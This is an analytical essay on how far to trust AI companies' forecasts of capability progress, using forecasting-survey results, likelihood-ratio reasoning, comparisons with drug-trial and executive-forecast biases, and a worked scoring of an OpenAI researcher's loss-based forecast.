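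More recent forecasts were much better. Epoch AI helped to score a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
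| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Where there are two starting figures, the second includes OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change from the latest scores would have missed by 30. The errors on software and hacking were both large enough to matter to a company planning its safeguards, but they were in opposite directions, so forecasters showed no general tendency to expect too much or too little.

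The forecasters did worse outside benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because their starting figure was out of date. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", but it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The forecasters weren't typical of the public, since most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later predicted the benchmark results at least as accurately, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the accuracy. A good record also isn't much protection against later surprises. Cotra, who came third, had to raise her January 2026 forecast of task lengths within two months.

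Some outside forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the group's AI 2027 scenario and found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though revenue was slightly ahead. If that ratio persisted, a change forecast for two years ahead would take about three. The longest record of this kind is from the State of AI Report, an investor's annual review. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

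### What insiders know

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to give company leaders' predictions extra weight because they have seen unreleased models, as many people do. They think this private information puts leaders a few months ahead at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast, because several companies are close to the state of the art and many publish their methods. They add that universities also have technical experts, and that such expertise helps little with simple trend extrapolation or with business questions, such as whether a larger model will pay for itself.

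They weigh these small advantages against a large incentive to say whatever helps the company. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who promoted scaling at OpenAI when it needed money for larger models. He then founded a company with much less capital and began to say that the age of scaling was over. They also cite a decade of overconfident forecasts about self-driving cars.

The incentive argument is convincing, but a few months of private information can greatly improve short-term forecasts. The survey shows this with FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. That jump was more than half of the total rise from 2% to 40.7% by the end of 2025, so anyone at OpenAI who already knew the result had a much better starting point than outsiders. Early knowledge of reasoning models would also have helped forecasters in early 2024, when extending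 the public trend gave forecasts that were far too low.

Amodei's March 2025 interview provides evidence both for and against the reliability of companies' predictions. He said Anthropic might reach its third safety level that year, meaning its models could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic introduced the matching safeguards in May as a precaution. The outsiders surveyed were less worried about OpenAI's similar threshold, giving it a 30% chance of being reached. In this case Amodei's warning was more useful than the survey, although both companies judged for themselves whether their models had reached the threshold.

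Insider knowledge should have helped most with the forecast about code, because Amodei could presumably have looked up Anthropic's figure. Yet in October 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that it held for many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's technical documents more than remarks like these, which seems right, because someone has to check a number before it goes into a technical document, whereas an executive can improvise in an interview.

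Redwood Research also roughly compares Amodei's forecast with its own author's. It interprets Amodei as giving a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and so a 35% chance of the miss that occurred. The Redwood author would have given the miss slightly more than twice that probability, a likelihood ratio of just over two in the author's favour. But the author made this estimate afterwards and had talked privately with Anthropic employees, so the comparison is not really between an insider and an outsider.

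Insiders can also disagree with their own company. In the same month as the interview, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In the interview, Amodei gave two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70% to 80% confidence, which allows until 2029. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats the statement to the government as the only official forecast of its kind from an AI company, and anyone scoring that forecast should use the statement's wording.

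Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is fair for a forecast made ten years ahead, but a two-year forecast that can be off by two years covers anything from immediate arrival to a four-year wait.

### How much the list can show

Of the four firm forecasts with a clear result, two were right and two were wrong. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be about 7% to 93%. The interval for the State of AI Report's 69 forecasts is still wide, at about 36% to 60%.

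These predictions aren't a random sample either. People who collect forecasts notice the bold ones, which are more likely to fail, and *2025 in AI predictions* warns of this effect in its own selection. AI Forecast Ledger, which logs the "loudest" predictions, has only one hit among five settled forecasts. One of its misses is Altman's statement that agents "may" join the workforce, which a more lenient judge could easily have left unscored. Companies, in contrast, favor their successes. OpenAI announced that it had met its intern target, but companies rarely publicize a miss.

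Success rates also don't account for how hard the predictions were. A leader could get a perfect record by predicting every year that models will improve, so comparing the list's 50% with the State of AI Report's 48% would be meaningless. For a useful comparison, insiders and outsiders would need to give probabilities for the same questions on the same day.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest a systematic study of every prominent insider's predictions over the past ten years. Researchers would need to choose the sources first, such as all interviews and official posts from five companies, and extract every dated forecast before looking up the results. They should also have several people judge the vague forecasts independently, since whether the "90 percent of the code" forecast came true still depends on which code is counted.

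## How much to discount a company's claim

Until someone carries out such a study, forecasters have to judge each company's claim using their own rough numbers. They can first estimate how likely the claim would be if the company had said nothing, then adjust that estimate based on how much more likely the company is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the company would make the claim either way, its statement gives them no reason to change the estimate, however confident it sounds.

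### Starting odds

The starting probability depends on the kind of claim and on how precise it is. The figures below assume that the company claims roughly what the existing curve or trend implies:

| Kind of claim | Precision | Starting probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with ten times the compute and the same recipe | Within 0.02 | 85% | Fitted curves have predicted loss well over longer ranges |
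| Score on a named benchmark with ten times the compute | Within 5 points | 60% | Open forecasts of single tasks missed by about 4 points, and post-training adds more error |
| Score on a capability index a year ahead | Within 5 points | 60% | The trend has held for a year at a time but broke in 2024 |
| A particular ability by a date | Met or not met | 45% | About half of past dated forecasts came true, and some forecasters graded themselves |

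These probabilities are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably move any of them by ten percentage points. A bolder claim should start with a much lower probability. If a company promises to double the recent pace of improvement in its index score, even 15% might be too high.

Suppose a company claims its index score will be within 5 points of the trend a year from now, and that the probability of this was 60% before the company said so. Assume the company would make the claim in 95% of the cases in which it is true. It would also make it in 60% of the cases in which it is false, because it needs investors and customers in bad years too. Out of 100 cases, the claim is true in 60, and the company makes it in 57 of them. It is false in the other 40, and the company makes it in 24 of them. So the claim is true in 57 of the 81 cases in which the company makes it, or about 70%.

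In odds, the calculation is shorter. A probability of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and multiplying the two gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, which is 70% again. The same sum works for other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How often, if the claim is true | How often, if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes the statement | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 70% |
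| The company says nothing | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 16% |
| An advance forecast passes | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% |
| An advance forecast fails | 10% | 80% | 0.13 | 16% |

Here, an advance forecast is a checkable prediction of an intermediate result, such as the index score six months from now. A correct forecast raises the probability that the main claim is true much more than the company's statement does, mainly because the forecast would usually be wrong if the claim were false.

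On these assumptions, silence should lower confidence in a claim as much as a failed test would. This holds only if a company nearly always publishes good news, and real companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to METR, Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a company stayed silent in 30% of cases where its claim was true and 40% of cases where it was false, silence would lower the 60% only to about 53%. But silence from a company that used to publish deserves attention. OpenAI publicised a forecast of GPT-4's loss and then released GPT-4.5 without one.

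The result depends mostly on how often the company would make the claim even if it were false. If that rate is 30% instead of 60%, making the claim raises the probability that it is true to 83%. If the rate is 90%, the probability hardly changes. The best way to estimate the rate is to look at what a company's leaders were saying before its results disappointed. Elon Musk predicted that AI smarter than any human would arrive in 2025, and then in 2026. If he would make the prediction every year, the likelihood ratio is 1 and listeners can ignore it.

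A ratio can also fall below 1 if a company talks more when it is in trouble. Narayanan and colleagues suspected something like this in late 2024, arguing that OpenAI's first reasoning model gave companies "an out" because they could now admit to problems with larger models and say they were switching to a new method. They also noted that insiders had long warned that outsiders would be alarmed if they knew what the companies knew, but when whistleblowers came forward, most of what they said about the models' dangers was the same speculation as everyone else's. Narayanan and colleagues' advice to stop deferring to insiders' forecasts amounts to a ratio of 1. That seems too low for a claim about the next few months, when private results can help a great deal with forecasting, and about right for a claim about the 2030s.

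It is easy to count the same evidence more than once. If three executives of one company make the same statement, the second and third add almost nothing, because all three have seen the same results and own shares in the same company. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each executive would wrongly raise the probability from 60% to 86%. Setting the starting probability from a public trend, then raising it because the company has published a chart of that trend, also counts the same evidence twice.

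### One smooth chart out of ten

A company that wants to show predictable progress can choose which results to publish. In one count of older, small models, 39% of tasks improved smoothly. At that rate, a company that tries ten independent tasks has a 99% chance (1 − 0.61^10) of finding at least one that improves smoothly, and an 82% chance of finding at least three.

If a company tests ten tasks and shows only its best chart, it could almost always show a smooth one, whether 39% or 80% of tasks scale smoothly. The chart therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, which makes it almost no evidence for the higher figure. If an outsider instead picks the ten tasks in advance and the company reports all of them, at least eight would be smooth 68% of the time if the true share is 80%, but 1% of the time if it is 39%. That result would have a likelihood ratio of more than 60. It takes the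 company no more work, but is much stronger evidence because the company can't leave out unfavorable results.

Real tasks are not independent. If all ten are versions of the same mathematics exam, their scores will tend to rise or stall together, and the 99% falls towards 39%. But large companies run far more than ten tests, and for each one they can also choose among scoring rules, prompts and ranges of model size.

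Selection can also happen among employees' forecasts. If ten employees each make an independent forecast with a 20% chance of coming true, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be right, and people at the company will probably remember that one. A recollection of a successful prediction is therefore much weaker evidence than a dated prediction.

### Interested forecasters in other fields

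Nobody has measured how often AI companies make confident statements that turn out to be false. Researchers have done something close to it for drug companies. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in medical journals:

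| The FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as a success | Published as a failure | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%). The table also gives the two rates needed for the odds method. Journals reported success for 97% of the trials the FDA counted as successes and 31% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3.2. A doctor who knew this could have started with a 51% chance that a given trial had succeeded, then raised it to 77% after reading a report of its success.

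Selection works much the same way in AI, since companies in both industries decide which of their own results to release. But drug companies had to name their main measure before a trial began, and the FDA held the full set of results. AI companies can choose the measure afterwards, and no regulator has the unreleased results. Their rate in bad cases is therefore probably above 31%, so the 60% in the example is plausible, though still a guess.

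Sponsorship has a smaller average effect across medicine as a whole. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies. Bias may not explain all of that difference, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of treatments they expect to work.

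Another problem is that company managers make their forecasts too precise. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market from financial executives. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but the ranges contained it 36% of the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide. The executives had little reason to mislead anyone about the market as a whole, so this was ordinary overconfidence. Those who were most overconfident about the market also gave overly narrow ranges for their own companies. This finding carries over to AI with few changes, so a forecaster should widen a company's stated range even after deciding that the company is honest.

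A company's self-interest can push its forecasts down as well as up, as earnings forecasts show. Large American companies report higher earnings than analysts expected about three-quarters of the time, partly because managers steer analysts towards figures that the company can beat. Managers benefit from a low forecast when it will be checked in three months, but a high forecast about the distant future can help to sell shares without any immediate consequences. AI companies face both pressures. OpenAI's prediction that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026, which was near enough for people to check, was much too cautious.

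Nuclear power is the worst case. Farmer and Lafond's figure, that costs were about three times the forecasts, comes from a 2009 review by Mark Cooper, a critic of the industry. But the US Congressional Budget Office, which had no stake in the matter, reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimates. The overruns were larger for reactors begun in the mid-1970s than for those begun a decade earlier, so forecasters had not learned from experience.

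The factor of three is a poor guide to AI capabilities. Each reactor was a huge building project, often of a new design, and safety rules changed during construction. The closest equivalent in AI is forecasting the cost and opening date of a data centre. A similar factor has appeared once in capability forecasts, when Redwood Research expected Anthropic to take two to three times as long as Amodei had said to reach the point where AI wrote 90% of its code. But one case can't justify tripling every date, and AI forecasts, unlike nuclear cost estimates, have missed in both directions.

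### What makes a statement worth more

A forecast deserves a higher likelihood ratio when the company would have found it hard to make if it were false. The simplest way to achieve this is to register the forecast in advance, and the best evidence for registration again comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main measure publicly, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards. Other things also changed, and the easiest treatments may have come first, but such a large fall is hard to explain without registration. Because the trials were publicly funded, researchers with nothing to sell were presumably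 also choosing flattering measures.

OpenAI said it registered its forecasts of GPT-4's coding results, but it did not name anyone outside the company who held them. A company that wants to keep a forecast secret until the model comes out can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the forecast file. If anyone later edits the file, its hash will no longer match the published one. The company would also have to announce how many forecasts it had registered, because otherwise it could register 20 and reveal only the most accurate one.

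Outside scoring helps most when the scorer can see everything and publish freely. METR's assessment of Anthropic was progress toward that but still fell short. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted. It disclosed that they did, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't weigh it themselves.

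Since September, Anthropic has planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They are meant to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. These tasks all concern the present, so to test a claim of predictability, the evaluators would also need to receive the company's forecast for its next model before training starts, and have permission to publish how it compared with the results, whatever the outcome. They would have to be willing to publish a failed forecast even if they lost their access for it.

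Rivals could do some of the checking. According to oaoage, Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and wants companies to track several measures, including overall ability, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A competitor with the data and the expertise to understand it would have a reason to expose exaggeration, unless both companies were using the same claim to raise money.

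A disclosure that hurts the company also deserves more trust. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and thezvi agrees that this was a real downside for OpenAI. That makes it less likely that OpenAI published the figures for show. The flat stretch in the chart before 2026 is embarrassing because OpenAI was telling investors at the time that scaling worked, and few companies would invent such a result. The steep improvement in 2026 is what any company would like to show, so it should get a larger discount even though it is in the same chart.

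Legal liability is a weaker check on forecasts than on statements of present fact. Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company attached meaningful warnings. This protection doesn't cover statements of present fact or forecasts made in an initial public offering. So a figure for a model's current loss in an annual report would deserve more trust than a prediction on the same page, and a prediction in an initial public offering prospectus would deserve more trust than the same prediction made a year later. Regulators have also acted on false statements about the present. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

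Risk warnings in company filings provide almost no evidence. Meta's annual report for 2023 told investors that there was no assurance AI would improve its products or benefit its business. A lawyer would include that sentence in good years and bad, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The accounts in a securities filing are more informative because auditors examine them. In early 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half. Both forecasts affect reported profits, but they concern how soon equipment will be out of date, and an investor can't use them to predict what the next model will be able to do.

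### Widening the range in both directions

Lowering a company's forecast, the obvious way to discount it, would often have made it less accurate, because progress has beaten many forecasts. Cutting the companies' predictions by a third in spring 2024, for example, would have made them worse. Independent forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and extending the Epoch Capabilities Index from early 2024 gave estimates that were far too low.

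A better way to discount the claim is to widen its range first and then move the centre part of the way towards the trend. Suppose a company predicts that its best model will gain 24 points on the index in a year, with a range of 22 to 26. If its executives are as overconfident as the ones who forecast the stock market, the range should be about 2.7 times as wide, or roughly 19 to 29. Epoch AI puts the trend for the leading models at 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov. Giving the company and the trend equal weight would move the centre to about 20 and the range to 15 to 26.

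The top of that range is still as high as anything the company predicted, but the bottom is 7 points lower than the company's, so most of the discount is at the low end. Whether to weight the company's forecast and the trend equally depends on the statement's likelihood ratio. The centre might move only a quarter of the way towards the trend for a registered forecast from a company with a good record, but it could move nearly all the way for an offhand remark.

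For safety planning, the top of the range matters more than the centre. A team that must have safeguards ready before a model gains 25 points can't dismiss the company's forecast just because it would help sell shares.

### Pachocki's forecast

Pachocki's forecast of transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 is a good test of the method because it includes specific numbers. It combines a claim about loss, an implied date and a claim about abilities, and the evidence for each is very different.

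The starting point is uncertain. The latest value Pachocki gives in words is about 0.76, for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which thezvi describes as a further step below GPT-6.2. gw guesses that the mathematical results came from GPT-6.2 or from a model built on the same base. If so, OpenAI already has a base model below 0.76 and is closer to the range than that figure suggests. If the internal model is the one at 0.76, then 0.76 is the right starting point.

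From 0.76, the time needed depends mostly on which past pace continues:

| Pace of improvement | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 | Weight | Chance of 0.70 by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 slope (0.156 a year) | 5 months | 6 months | 35% | 95% |
| From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76 (0.075 a year) | 10 months | 13 months | 35% | 80% |
| Slope before 2026 (0.022 a year) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years | 30% | 10% |

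The times run from about September 2026, when the model at 0.76 probably appeared. OpenAI would enter the range in early 2027 at the fast pace and in mid-2029 at the slow one. The weights are judgements, and the fast slope gets no more weight than the middle one because it rests on less than a year of data and may partly reflect a backlog of delayed work. Each 0.01 reduction in the starting value would shorten the time by less than a month at the fast pace and by more than five months at the slow one.

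A calculation from compute gives a similar spread. With the exponent of 0.18 used earlier and a floor of 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about four times the effective compute, or six to seven months at fifteenfold growth a year. With a floor of 0.65, it takes about 80 times the effective compute, or more than a year and a half. If the floor is above 0.70, OpenAI will never reach the range. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki also acknowledges that a small fall in loss close to the floor would be a large advance.

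Weighting the last column gives about a 64% chance that OpenAI reaches 0.70 by the end of 2027. Pachocki presumably knows which training runs the company has planned, but the forecast has no date, and Pachocki's remark about 2027 is too hedged to supply one. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 therefore seems enough, and it raises the chance to about 66%. By the end of 2029, slow progress has had two more years to reach 0.70, so the chance is about 83% before accounting for the forecast. A ratio of 1.3 raises that to about 86%. The ratio is higher for this date because Pachocki has probably seen results from smaller models that outsiders haven't.

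The claim about abilities is the weakest part because it doesn't specify any. KIberblick reports that Pachocki does not know which abilities will arrive and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. The argument rests on past cases in which new abilities appeared at particular loss levels. Fluent conversation came at a loss of about 0.99, with GPT-3.5, and usable step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, with GPT-4. Large gains in computer security and mathematics followed below 0.8. When OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

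The matches are striking, and Raschka, who has no stake in OpenAI, is also fascinated by how well loss still tracks the performance people perceive. But Pachocki picked the abilities after seeing them, and models have improved so quickly that almost any range of loss would include an ability that could be called transformative. Some of the largest changes also came without any fall in loss. In the figures that oaoage reports from Anthropic, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but o1's capability score is 15.5 points higher. Ivanov found that open-weight models gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index at constant loss (95% range 4.8 to 9.0).

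If OpenAI reaches a loss of 0.70, there is perhaps a 90% chance that experts in some field will call an AI result transformative within a year. But the chance might be 80% even if the loss stayed at 0.76 for the whole period, because post-training would continue. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so counting such a result as a success would give Pachocki credit for something that would probably have happened anyway.

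Scoring is harder still because an ability can appear long after a model reaches a given loss. The mathematical results came almost as soon as OpenAI changed models. But Pachocki also treats the reasoning in GPT-4 as the starting point for reasoning models, and the first of those came out 18 months after GPT-4. A defender of the forecast could reasonably ask for that much time, and by then post-training would have changed the models a great deal.

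A fair test needs someone outside OpenAI to list the abilities now, for example as 20 benchmarks on which the best agents currently complete less than 10% of the tasks. SWE-CoWork, which KIberblick mentions, would be suitable. It places coding agents in a simulated company, and the best agents pass almost two-thirds of its individual checks but fully complete only 8 of its 101 tasks. The forecast would count as correct if an OpenAI model built on a base model at 0.70 or below completed at least half of the tasks on ten of the 20 benchmarks within a year of that base model's first evaluation.

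The starting probability that a particular ability would arrive by a given date was 45%. Pachocki's statement warrants a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, since someone who doesn't know which abilities are coming can't have private information about these 20 tests. That raises the probability to about 50%.

| Part of the forecast | Version to score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An OpenAI base model reaches 0.70 or lower on the same held-out code by the end of 2029 | 85% |
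| Date | It does so by the end of 2027 | 65% |
| Abilities | Once that happens, a model built on it passes the 20-benchmark test within a year | 50% |

There is about a one-in-three chance that OpenAI reaches the range by the end of 2027 and a resulting model then passes the test. If companies adopt the common limits that Pachocki proposes and OpenAI deliberately stops short of 0.70, the first two rows should be void, because the company would have chosen not to find out. The date estimate is the easiest of the three to improve. If OpenAI disclosed that its internal model was already at 0.72, it would reach 0.70 in about 11 months even at the slow pace, and the 65% should rise to around 90%.
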